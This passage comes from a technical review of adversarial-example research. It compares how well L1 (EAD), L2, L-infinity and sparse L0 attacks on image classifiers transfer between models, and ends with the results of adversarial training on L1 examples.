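No recent study appears to compare L1 examples with L2 and L-infinity examples on equal terms under these conditions. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that researchers have mostly tested sparse attacks such as EAD and L1-APGD with full access to the model, and have paid much less attention to transfer.

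The newest transfer results for sparse attacks come from attacks that limit the number of changed pixels (L0) instead of the total change. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) ran several gradient-based attacks that changed 10% to 13% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The attacks fooled their source model, a ResNet-50, on nearly every image. The same images fooled five other convolutional networks at most 20% of the time on average, and five vision transformers, which process an image as a set of related patches, at most 7% of the time.

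The main evidence on EAD itself is older.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial examples from each of 18 ImageNet networks on the other 17, giving 306 source-target pairs. The networks came from seven families, including VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet. Pin-Yu Chen, the EAD paper's first author, also co-wrote this study.

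In untargeted attacks on large images and across network designs, the two L-infinity attacks transferred best, with the one-step fast gradient method (FGSM) ahead of I-FGSM. EAD came third, still ahead of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack. Su and colleagues give the rates as 18 by 18 grids without averages, but they write that EAD stayed "far behind I-FGSM" even with a large κ.

However, the L-infinity attacks could make much larger changes. I-FGSM ran with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On a 299 × 299 image, the smallest of these allows an L2 size of up to 52 and an L1 size of up to 26,800. EAD's average L2 and L1 sizes on Inception v3 at κ = 0 were 1.6 and 41. A larger κ would have increased these sizes, but in the feature-squeezing test on CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 70 made EAD's L2 size only about seven times larger. Su and colleagues did not match the attacks by distortion or visibility,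 so their ranking is not evidence of which norm's attacks transfer better at equal size.

A high κ also puts EAD at a disadvantage in this study, because the transfer rates count every image, including those on which the attack failed on the source model. On the small network MobileNet-0.50-160, attacks at κ = 40 almost never reached that margin. Su and colleagues explain that networks produce logits on different scales, so the same κ can be easy to reach on one network and nearly impossible on another. Using the same κ is therefore a reasonable way to match two attacks on one source model, but not to compare results from different source models.

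Transfer depended heavily on the source model. Examples from the two VGG networks transferred well to all the others, while most examples from other networks worked only within their own family. I-FGSM examples transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, but often much less well to other designs. Transfer could also differ by direction, as examples from VGG16 fooled Inception v2, but few examples from Inception v2 fooled VGG. A test in which the source and target share a design, like most of the early EAD experiments, therefore gives little evidence of how well examples transfer to an unfamiliar network.

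### What to hold equal

The same value of ε allows perturbations of very different sizes in different norms. Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, ran L1, L2 and L-infinity versions of several attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and tested transfer across three networks. The L-infinity versions generally transferred best, but ε was 1.0 in every norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ε of 1.0 places no limit on the perturbation, while an L1 ε of 1.0 is a twelfth of the usual value. The L-infinity images were also visibly more distorted by a standard measure of image similarity.

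Attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in L2 size. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, studied seven L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, all capped at 16 intensity levels per value. They computed examples on four source models and tested them on nine targets. They measured L2 size as the root mean square change per value, which doesn't depend on image size. It was about 7 levels for ordinary PGD, about 12 for versions with momentum, and close to the full 16 for FGSM, which moves every value to the limit in one step. They suggest that FGSM transfers better than PGD because of this larger L2 size, which would also explain the top of Su and colleagues' ranking.

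In their main experiment, Chen, Tao and colleagues stopped every attack when it reached the same loss on the source model. The attacks with larger L2 sizes generally transferred better. When they added a term that rewarded a larger L2 size and again stopped at the same loss, transfer rose for every attack and every source model.

Matching by loss on the source model is much like matching by κ, so this result is also relevant to EAD. At κ = 0 on ImageNet, EAD's perturbations had an average L2 size more than twice that of the Carlini–Wagner attack's. EAD's better transfer in Su and colleagues' study may therefore come partly from its larger L2 perturbations. On MNIST, EAD still transferred better at similar L2 sizes, but nobody seems to have repeated that check on ImageNet.

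When Chen, Tao and colleagues fixed the root mean square change at 15 levels, nearly all the attacks transferred equally well. But each value could change by at most 16 levels, so a root mean square of 15 required changing at least 88% of the values. The perturbations could differ in which values went up or down, but none could be sparse. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sparse perturbation would transfer as well as a dense one of equal L2 size.

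L2 size also predicted transfer to commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent 36,000 adversarial images to image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. A perturbation's L2 size correlated with success far more strongly than its L-infinity size did, and perturbations with a large L-infinity size but a small L2 size could transfer poorly. Sparse perturbations tend to have this combination of sizes, but the study's nine attacks did not include EAD.

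Mao and colleagues also found that raising κ often did not improve transfer. The gap between the softmax probabilities of the top two labels predicted transfer better than the gap between their logits. This could explain why raising κ often did not help, since a logit lead of 5 already makes the wrong label about 150 times as probable as the runner-up, and a larger lead hardly changes the probabilities. On MNIST, by contrast, transfer to the defended networks kept improving well beyond κ = 10.

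Dai and colleagues propose comparing how visibly attacks alter an image when their success rates are equal. To do this, they run each attack at a range of budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255. Attacks that transfer well usually produce worse-looking images than plain PGD at the same budget, but at equal success rates their images score better on almost all of the nine image-quality measures, because these attacks need a smaller budget to succeed as often.

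This method would suit comparing norms because it needs no shared unit of distortion. Dai and colleagues used it only for L-infinity attacks, and their average success rate includes the source model, so it overstates transfer. They also needed many quality measures because no single one captures what people notice.

One of their results raises a doubt about the sparse approach. Giving a momentum version of I-FGSM a penalty on the largest single change lowered a standard measure of perceptual difference by 31%, with a similar success rate. EAD also makes large single changes, but the penalty might not help it as much, because EAD makes them to only a few values, while an L-infinity attack pushes a large share of values to its limit.

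### Limiting the number of pixels

Three L0 attacks are the usual baselines. PGD0 takes ordinary gradient steps and then keeps only the allowed number of changed pixels. SparseFool solves a series of L1 problems, and GreedyFool adds the most influential pixels a few at a time. All three work on one image and one source model.

In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021), He, Wang and colleagues argue that these attacks overfit because they find pixels that matter to one network's gradient on one image, and other networks don't depend on the same pixels. They instead train a generator network on the whole ImageNet training set to turn any image into an adversarial one. After training, the generator needs no gradients and takes 6 milliseconds per image.

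The generator first compresses the image into an internal code. One branch then uses the code to produce an amount of change r for every colour value, up to a chosen cap. Another branch gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and rounding the scores at 0.5 produces a mask m of zeros and ones. The perturbation is the product

δ = r · m

so only pixels with a mask value of 1 change. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would prevent the second branch from learning. During training the generator therefore rounds each score with a probability of one half and learns only from the scores left unrounded.

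The training loss combines the Carlini–Wagner attack loss, a penalty on the L1 size of the mask, and a penalty on the distance between the scores and their rounded values. When He and colleagues removed the mask and penalised the L1 size of the perturbation instead, the generator changed 83% of the pixels. EAD avoids this problem with its shrink-or-reset step.

They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs using Inception v3 as the source model, with no cap on how far a pixel could move. They tuned the older attacks to change a similar share of pixels:

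| Attack | Pixels changed | Inception v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.56% | 56.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| SparseFool | 0.52% | 100% | 11.8% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| GreedyFool | 0.67% | 100% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| Generator | 0.46% | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |

The generator changed about 410 pixels per image and fooled VGG16 more often than it fooled its own source model. Its advantage was less consistent when ResNet-50 was the source. It still did much better on VGG16 and DenseNet-161, but on Inception v3 it fooled 25.9% of images, while GreedyFool fooled 29.1%. He et al. suspect that this is because ResNet-50 and Inception v3 take images of different sizes. Su et al. had found that resizing an adversarial image can greatly weaken its transfer, so they cropped or padded images instead.

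The attacks changed roughly the same share of pixels but did not use the same amount of computation. The generator learned from the full training set, while the older attacks started afresh on each image. To see how much the extra data helped, He and colleagues also trained a separate generator on each test image alone. The success rate rose to 87% on the source model but fell from 64% to 44% on ResNet-50, which supports the overfitting explanation. The single-image version was still twice as successful as PGD0 on ResNet-50, so some of the advantage must come from other parts of the method.

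These attacks are sparse, but their perturbations can be very large in L1. Changing all three colour values of 410 pixels by the full range would give an L1 size of about 1,200, while the usual L1 budget for ImageNet is 40. Good transfer under an L0 limit therefore does not show that L1 examples at ordinary budgets transfer well.

### More pixels and a tighter cap

When no pixel value could change by more than 10 intensity levels, the generator had to change 14.5% of the image's pixels, about 30 times as many as before, and it fooled ResNet-50 on 45% of images. PGD0 changed the same share of pixels and fooled it on 10% of images, while GreedyFool changed 18% and fooled it on 11%.

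He and colleagues then varied the weight of the sparsity penalty. They compared the results with two generators that change almost every pixel, GAP and cross-domain perturbations, under the same cap and with the same source model, Inception v3:

| Attack | Pixels changed | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse generator | 8.0% | 32.8% | 36.0% | 20.6% |
| Sparse generator | 14.5% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 29.0% |
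| Sparse generator | 27.5% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 54.3% |
| Sparse generator | 39.3% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 76.8% |
| GAP | 99.0% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Cross-domain | 99.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 83.8% |

When it changed 39% of the pixels, the sparse generator transferred better than GAP to all three targets and nearly as well as the cross-domain attack. He and colleagues conclude that many of the changes in a dense attack are redundant. If every changed value moved by the full cap, the sparse perturbation would have about 39% of the dense one's L1 size and 63% of its L2 size, so the sparse attack may also need a smaller perturbation overall. But the three generators differ in design and training as well as in sparsity, and the sparse one transferred clearly less well than either dense attack when it changed less than 30% of the pixels.

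Targeted transfer was poor. He and colleagues tried two target labels, "vulture" and "bubble", without a cap. For "vulture", the generator succeeded on 34% of images against the source model and at most 0.4% against any other network. GreedyFool produced the label for every image on the source model but almost never on other networks.

Success rates were higher for "bubble", at 10.4% on ResNet-50, 9.1% on VGG16 and 3.7% on DenseNet-161. PGD0 never produced this label on its source model, but it did on VGG16 for 6.5% of images. Some networks may tend to classify speckled images as "bubble", in which case part of the generator's success with this label isn't targeted transfer.

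### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) improves on the older attacks without using a generator. It also splits the perturbation into amounts and a mask, but optimises both for each image individually. Every pixel has a continuous score, and the attack changes only the pixels with the highest scores. Gradient steps adjust the scores and the amounts. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask stays the same for three steps in a row, the scores are reset to random values.

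One version updates only the amounts for pixels in the current mask. The other also updates the rest, weighted by their scores, so that a pixel already has a useful amount of change if it enters the mask later. Zhong and Liu compared both with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients. Each attack could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by any amount:

| Attack | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
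|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, mask pixels only | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 40.0% | 56.7% |

For this test, Zhong and Liu set the step sizes to 0.75. The success rates on the source models were only 51% to 65%, although Sparse-PGD had fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image in their main experiments. Examples generated from ResNet-18 with the "all pixels" version fooled VGG11 slightly more often than ResNet-18, where the rate was 52.7%. The settings that transfer well evidently differ from those that best fool the source model.

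### Vision transformers and limits on each image

Song and Jung tested both kinds of sparse attack on newer networks. They used ResNet-50 as the source, with a cap of 10 intensity levels and a target of about 10% of the pixels. They included He and colleagues' generator, TSAA, and two later ones. EGS-TSSA can change pixels only in regions that are important to the source model, and GPG learns to imitate PGD perturbations.

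Song and Jung's own contribution concerns the weight λ on the sparsity penalty, which earlier generators keep fixed for long stretches of training. After each pass through the data, they compare the share of changed pixels ρ with the target share ρ* and update

v ← (1 − c) · v + g · (ρ − ρ*)/ρ*, then λ ← max(0, λ + v)

Here g sets the strength of the correction, and c controls how quickly earlier corrections fade. If the generator changes 15% of the pixels and the target is 10%, the relative error is +0.5, which raises the penalty. If it changes only 5%, the relative error is −0.5, which lowers the penalty and lets the generator change more pixels again.

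The table gives average success rates. In the last column, which covers all ten target networks, an attack counts as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the pixels in the attacked image.

| Attack | Average pixels changed | Five convolutional networks | Five transformers | All ten, limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels | 10.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
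| TSAA | 10.9% | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.2% | 29.2% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| GPG | 11.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| TSAA with feedback | 10.0% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.8% | 42.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |

Every attack averaged less than 14% on the transformers. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that draws sparse shapes over an image, showed the same pattern, with moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and lower transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

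Success rates also vary widely among the convolutional networks, which the averages don't show. TSAA with feedback fooled Wide ResNet-50, which is similar in design to the source model, on 75% of images, but Inception v3 on only 12%.

The last column reverses the order of the older methods. A generator meets its pixel target only on average, so it can change more pixels in difficult images. More than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG changed more than 10% of the pixels, so they count as failures under the stricter rule. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD, which enforce the limit on every image, outperform all three generators without feedback under this rule. The rule somewhat disadvantages generators trained for an average of 10%, since a lower target would have kept more of their images within the limit. At a limit of 12%, GPG nearly matched PGD0, at 13.5% against 13.7%.

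Feedback may help less than it appears to. Song and Jung retrained TSAA, and their version fooled DenseNet-161 on 29% of images. He et al. had reported 51% for the same source model, target and cap, with a similar share of pixels changed. Feedback raised Song and Jung's figure to 59%, so much of the improvement on this network could come from a weak baseline. Feedback also lowered success on some targets, including Inception v3 and the transformer Swin-T, and gave EGS-TSSA no consistent benefit.

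## Why L1 examples might transfer better

In the experiments of 2017 and 2018, EAD's examples usually fooled other models more often than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same confidence margin. There are four possible explanations:

- EAD removes small changes that work only against the source model.
- EAD can reach a larger confidence margin with the same visible change.
- Different models tend to agree on which few pixels matter most, and an L1 attack concentrates on those pixels.
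- The target models had defences that left them open to large changes in single pixels. If so, EAD exploits a gap in those defences and need not transfer better in general.

### One source model and two targets

The linear model with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 can serve as a source model. An attacker has to lower its score by 0.8, and the smallest ways to do so are (0.2, 0, 0, 0) in L1, (0.145, 0.073, 0.036, 0.036) in L2 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) in L-infinity. Suppose the attacker now tries these perturbations on two other models, whose scores must also fall by 0.8:

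| Target and its weights | Fall from L1 change | Fall from L2 change | Fall from L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A: (4, −2, 1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Target B: (1, 2, 4, 1) | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.8 |

Only the L1 change fools Target A, and only the L-infinity change fools Target B. The L1 change works if the target gives a large weight to the source's most important input, whatever its other weights are. The L-infinity change works if the target's weights have the same signs as the source's, even if their sizes are in a different order. The L2 change depends on both signs and sizes, and here it fools neither target.

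### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general rule for how much of an attack's effect carries over to another model. To first order, an L2 attack with budget ε raises the target's loss by

ε × (L2 size of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients)

For L2, the cosine is the share of a direct attack's effect that the transferred attack achieves. It is 0.64 for Target A and 0.59 for Target B, and multiplying these by 0.8 gives the L2 column of the table. For L1, the share is instead the target's weight on the source's top input divided by the target's largest weight, which is 100% for Target A and 25% for Target B. For L-infinity, another measure gives shares of 50% for Target A and 100% for Target B. The rule itself therefore favors no norm.

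Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on images of the digits 8 and 9, training the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better the two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to being as effective as a direct one. Strongly regularised source models, which learn smoother functions, produced examples that transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data. A less regularised model's loss can vary a lot between training sets, so an attack may exploit a weakness that only that model has.

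Mądry and colleagues had also compared the gradients of two ordinary, separately trained MNIST networks for the same image and found them somewhat correlated. When they trained both networks on one-step attacks, the correlation fell, and so did transfer.

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, transfer depended heavily on how the source and target were trained. PGD examples from an ordinary network left a PGD-trained network of the same design with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% on unaltered images. Examples from another PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy to 57.7%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that adversarially trained sources gave more transferable examples than ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues' tests showed the same pattern for PGD-trained targets but not for ordinary ones. Most of the early EAD experiments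 paired an ordinary source with a defended target, which is a poor match on this evidence.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still attributes transfer to model complexity and to how well perturbations align with a model's weights. No theory from 2025 or 2026 appears to predict which norm's examples transfer best.

### Perturbations that two models share

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, asked whether a perturbation that fools two models has to exist at all. They assume that a smooth function turns random Gaussian codes into images, so that moving a code by a distance r changes the image by at most L·r in L2. They then take any two classifiers that disagree on at most a share D of these images, with no label covering more than about half of them. For at least the following share of images, a single perturbation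 of L2 size ε or less changes both classifiers' labels:

1 − 1.25 · exp(−(ε/L)²/2) − 2D

If the classifiers disagree on 1% of images and ε is 2L, this share is 81%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on how smooth the function is.

The theorem guarantees only that such a perturbation exists, and an attack on one of the models may not find it. It also isn't evidence for sparse changes in particular, since a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 can have an L1 size of almost 28, more than twice the usual L1 budget.

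### Small changes that suit only the source

Chen and colleagues explain EAD's transfer in one sentence, attributing it to the shrink-or-reset step, which they say makes EAD "a robust version" of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Lu and colleagues add that the L1 penalty removes unnecessary changes to insignificant pixels.

A weak point in this argument is that EAD uses the source model's gradient to measure a pixel's importance. A pixel with little effect on the source model's output may have a large effect on the target's, as with the third input of Target B. Removing a change improves transfer only if that change would have hindered the attack on the target.

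That does happen with Target A. The L2 perturbation lowers the second input, which raises this target's score. Without that change, the score falls by 0.65 instead of 0.51. But removing it also reduces the fall on the source model from 0.8 to 0.65, so the attacker has to enlarge the remaining changes by 22%. The resulting perturbation fools both models but has an L2 size of 0.19 instead of 0.17. The improvement comes partly from removing a harmful change and partly from making the others larger.

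A fair test should therefore compare weak and strong L1 penalties at the same L2 size. Sharma and Chen's results for the L-infinity-trained MNIST model allow a rough comparison, because they include success rates and average sizes at several margins for three values of β. Each column in the table below starts from one Carlini–Wagner result, and the EAD figures are interpolated between published EAD results to match its L2 size.

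| Attack | One source, targeted (L2 5.46) | One source, untargeted (L2 3.87) | Three sources, targeted (L2 4.86) | Three sources, untargeted (L2 3.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 52% | 47% | 69% | 71% |
| EAD, β = 0.0001 | 51% | 47% | 72% | 72% |
| EAD, β = 0.001 | 59% | 56% | 78% | 84% |
| EAD, β = 0.01 | 68% | 67% | 76% | 77% |

EAD with the weakest L1 penalty does about as well as the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the difference in optimisers seems to matter little at equal size and moderate margins. With one source model, raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 adds 17 points in the targeted test and 20 in the untargeted one. This is fairly good evidence that the L1 penalty itself helps against this target.

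With three sources, the best gains from a stronger penalty are 6 and 12 points. We would expect this if EAD removes changes that work only on the source, because a perturbation that has to fool three networks at once should contain fewer such changes for the penalty to remove.

These estimates are rough because the published sizes are averages over successful examples only, and the three-source figures for β = 0.01 are interpolated across the wide gap between κ = 10 and κ = 30. All the estimates also come from a single target model, which is known to be vulnerable to concentrated changes.

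### A larger margin for the same visible change

Attacks that push an image further past the decision boundary generally transfer better, as Demontis and colleagues note. If EAD can push an image further before people notice the change, an attacker has a reason to prefer it.

Whether EAD can use a larger margin than the Carlini–Wagner attack without making the changes more visible depends on how one measures visibility. In the one-source targeted test, the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 50 had an average L1 size of 82 and succeeded on 52% of images. At the same L1 size, EAD with β = 0.01 could reach a margin of about 64 and would succeed on about 78%. So if people notice the total amount of change, EAD can use a larger margin.

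The argument fails if L2 is the better measure of size. At the L2 size in the table's first column, EAD reached a margin of about 57 with the weakest penalty and about 51 with the strongest. The strongest penalty still gave the higher success rate, so something other than the margin must have helped. A larger margin also can't explain EAD's lead in comparisons at equal κ.

### Agreement on the most influential pixels

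As target A shows, an L1 attack could transfer better if models agree on which pixels matter most. But this favours L1 in general only if models agree more closely on those pixels than on the rest.

Suppose each of a target's weights equals the source's corresponding weight plus an independent random error of typical size s. All three perturbations then lower the target's score by 0.8 on average. The typical deviation from that average is s times the perturbation's L2 size, or 0.2s for the L1 and L-infinity changes and 0.17s for the L2 change. The L2 change is therefore the most reliable, although the L1 change acts on the input with the largest weight. The L1 change depends on the error in a single weight, whereas spreading a change over several inputs lets some of the errors cancel.

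The EAD experiments did not measure whether models agree more closely on the top pixels. In their work on ImageNet, He and colleagues argue that sparse attacks overfit to pixels that matter only to the source network, which suggests that models may not agree more closely on them.

Demontis and colleagues found another case where changing only a few inputs was a disadvantage. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool with L2 perturbations of digit images. One tree labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack crossed that threshold by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack alters nearly every pixel, so it is likely to change the result of at least one such test on every path through a tree.

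For Android malware, Demontis and colleagues used an L1 attack that could add up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to a malicious app. Random forests resisted this attack much better. They attribute the difference to sparsity, because a few changed features are unlikely to affect every tree. The two tests used different data as well as different norms, so they don't isolate the effect of sparsity. Still, the result suggests that sparse changes transfer poorly to models that combine evidence from many inputs.

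### The gap left by L-infinity training

The case for a gap in the defence is strongest for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model. When they examined its first layer, they found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter takes one pixel value x and computes

output = max(0, a · (x − t))

where a and t are constants that the network learned during training. The layer therefore turns the image into three copies with different thresholds t. A black pixel produces no output until its value rises above the threshold.

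For example, a filter might have a = 1 and t = 0.3, where 0.3 is the largest change made to any pixel in training. If an attacker raises 100 black pixels to 0.3, the perturbation has an L1 size of 30 and an L2 size of 3, but the filter's output stays at zero. If the attacker instead turns nine black pixels white, the L2 size is still 3 and the L1 size is only 9, but each of these pixels produces an output of 0.7, for a total of 6.3.

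Tramèr and Boneh explain that PGD within the L-infinity budget does not expose this weakness because it cannot switch on the filters for most black pixels, so the loss it searches is smooth and nearly flat. Direct attacks that allow larger changes are hindered by gradient masking. A transfer attack avoids the masking because an ordinary source network has useful gradients at black pixels. EAD can follow those gradients and push a few pixels well past the threshold.

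The model's apparent resistance to L2 attacks was misleading for a related reason. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows an L2 size of up to 8.4. A perturbation within that budget reaches this size only if it changes all 784 pixels by 0.3. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of just 1 but exceeds the L-infinity limit.

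Schott and colleagues found that their Pointwise Attack fooled the L-infinity-trained model more easily than an undefended network. The attack had to change a median of only 4 pixels to fool the trained model, compared with 9 for the undefended one.

Their transfer tests used L2 and L-infinity attacks, which produced mostly dense perturbations. The transferred perturbations needed a median L2 size of 1.1 to fool the undefended network, about the same as the best direct attack. They needed 3.7 to fool the L-infinity-trained model, although a direct attack that used only the predicted labels needed 1.4. Transfer therefore worked well against the undefended network but badly against the L-infinity-trained model, which supports the idea that EAD's large lead here comes from the target model.

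Thresholding may not be the only cause of the weakness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes similar filters in another L-infinity-trained MNIST model. But the number of these filters did not consistently predict robustness, and a model with more of them could resist label-only attacks better than one with fewer.

A gap in L-infinity training also can't explain EAD's results on other targets. Defensive distillation does not limit changes in any particular norm, yet EAD led by roughly 8 points against it when perturbations had equal L2 size. In the study of local intrinsic dimensionality, EAD also transferred better between ordinary networks, though its perturbations may have been larger.

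MagNet is a less clear case, but its reliance on squared error doesn't fully explain its weakness. EAD still evaded MagNet when it was trained on absolute error instead, and MagNet's default MNIST detectors already measured reconstruction error in both L1 and L2.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would run EAD on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with β rising from zero, so that the optimiser stays the same. It would compare perturbations of equal L2 size on every attacked image, including those that fail to transfer. The targets would include ordinary networks of other designs, models trained on L-infinity examples and models trained on L1 examples. The four explanations predict different results:

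| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| EAD removes changes that suit only the source | A stronger L1 penalty helps against ordinary targets too, but less as the number of source models grows |
| EAD can afford a larger margin | The L1 penalty helps only where it allows a larger margin at the same visible size |
| Models agree on the top pixels | The L1 penalty helps against ordinary targets even with many sources, and gradients agree more closely at the top pixels than elsewhere |
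| The defence has a gap | The L1 penalty helps against L-infinity-trained targets but not against ordinary or L1-trained ones |

The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues could help test why L1 examples might transfer better. They can produce two perturbations of the same image with equal L1 size, one with large changes to single values and one without. If the large changes improve transfer only to L-infinity-trained models, the likely cause is that L-infinity training does not protect against such changes. If they also improve transfer to ordinary networks, concentrating the perturbation in fewer values must help for some other reason.

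## Training on L1 examples

The claim that L1 examples complement adversarial training rests on one experiment in the EAD paper. Chen and colleagues picked 1,000 MNIST training images at random and attacked each one towards all nine wrong labels, once with EAD under the L1 rule and once with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which produced 9,000 adversarial examples per attack. They added one or both sets to the training images, with the correct labels, and retrained the network. Then they attacked the retrained networks on test images, with random wrong labels as targets. The table shows the average distortion each attack needed.

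| Added to the training set | Carlini–Wagner L1 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD L1 | EAD L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 | 1.97 | 14.1 | 2.21 |
| EAD examples | 26.1 | 2.47 | 17.0 | 2.65 |
| Carlini–Wagner examples | 25.0 | 2.47 | 15.5 | 2.63 |
| Both | 27.3 | 2.51 | 16.8 | 2.66 |

Both attacks still succeeded on 100% of the images in every row, so the retrained networks are more resilient only in that an attacker has to change the image more. They also classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, so they lost almost no accuracy.

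Training on EAD examples was at least as useful as training on Carlini–Wagner examples, even against the Carlini–Wagner attack. It raised that attack's L1 distortion by 16%, compared with 11% for training on Carlini–Wagner examples, and both raised the attack's L2 distortion by 25%.

The evidence that the two kinds of example complement each other is weaker. Training on both sets instead of EAD examples alone raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's L1 distortion by another 5% and its L2 distortion by 2%. It did not raise EAD's L1 distortion, which was 16.8 with both sets and 17.0 with EAD examples alone. With the elastic-net rule instead, EAD's L1 distortion was higher with both sets (20.1) than with EAD examples alone (19.5). The combined set was also twice as large, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain on 18,000 examples from a single attack, so these small gains may come from the number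 of examples rather than their variety.

Measured by L1 distortion, the retrained networks were no harder to attack than a network protected by defensive distillation, which both attacks break. On a network distilled at a temperature of 100, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed slightly more L1 distortion than after training on both sets, with an average of 28.0, but less L2 distortion, at 2.30.

### Fixed examples and examples from other models

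Chen and colleagues computed their examples once, on the original network. Retraining moves the decision boundaries, and the attacker then looks near the new boundaries for examples that were not in the training data. Recomputing the examples for every batch solves this problem.

The added examples were probably also easy to learn. Examples made at the paper's default margin of κ = 0 rarely transfer between networks, so a retrained network might have classified most of the 9,000 correctly without training on them.

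For the retrained network, these are transferred examples. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately used such examples in ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on ordinary images and adversarial examples, some of which come from other networks that are already trained. Those other networks stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken their examples by distorting its own gradient, as it can when it trains only on its own one-step examples.

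Ensemble adversarial training is mainly a defence against transfer attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues used it with L-infinity examples. They point out that iterative attacks cause more errors than one-step attacks at the same perturbation budget, but transfer less often. So the examples that cause the most errors in their source network are not necessarily the best ones for training another.

EAD examples with a large margin transferred well between MNIST networks, so they would be an obvious choice for this kind of training. The 2017 experiment doesn't test this, since it used one source network and no margin.

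### How training against L1 attacks collapses

Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training runs a new attack on every batch. It worked for L-infinity and L2 budgets, but early attempts with L1 went badly. Croce and Hein report that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 network on L1 PGD examples and got less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. In 2020, Liu, Tang and colleagues' L1-trained network seemed robust to the PGD attack used in training, but another L1 attack cut its robust accuracy by more than half. Both groups got better L1 robustness by training on several norms at once.

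In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network becomes robust to the attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to other attacks with the same budget. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020 for L-infinity training with a one-step attack. A common remedy was to use more steps, but that was not enough for L1 training.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure with a ten-step attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on SLIDE examples at ε = 12, with SLIDE changing 1% of the values at each step. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and a much stronger test attack, 100-step L1-APGD. After about 4,000 training iterations, its robust accuracy under L1-APGD fell abruptly to nearly zero on both training and test images. Its accuracy under ten-step SLIDE stayed high, so testing with only the training attack would not have revealed the failure.

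Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation, but they hypothesize that SLIDE's examples all have about the same sparsity, so the network is never trained on most of the perturbations that the budget allows. This is plausible because ten steps of 31 values each, starting from the unaltered image, can change at most 310 of the 3,072 values. An L1 budget of 12 also permits small changes to all of them.

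They prevented the collapse by letting SLIDE change 5% of the values at each step. The final robust accuracy was only about 50%, which they attributed to the weaker attack.

This result supports only part of the hypothesis. The 5% version of SLIDE also uses a fixed number of values and did not collapse, so fixed sparsity alone can't cause the failure. It seems to matter more that the training examples were very sparse. Tramèr and Boneh also noticed overfitting with a fixed percentage, and dealt with it by drawing the percentage at random and running 20 steps. Their remedy changes the variety of the examples, the density of some of them and the strength of the attack together, so it doesn't show which change helped.

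### Training with L1-APGD

Croce and Hein replaced SLIDE with ten steps of L1-APGD, which adjusts how many values it changes as it runs. They left out the shrinking budget and started by changing a twentieth of the values, about 154, instead of the usual fifth. In such a short run, the attack revises this number after every step, so the number can change up to nine times per attack and differ between images.

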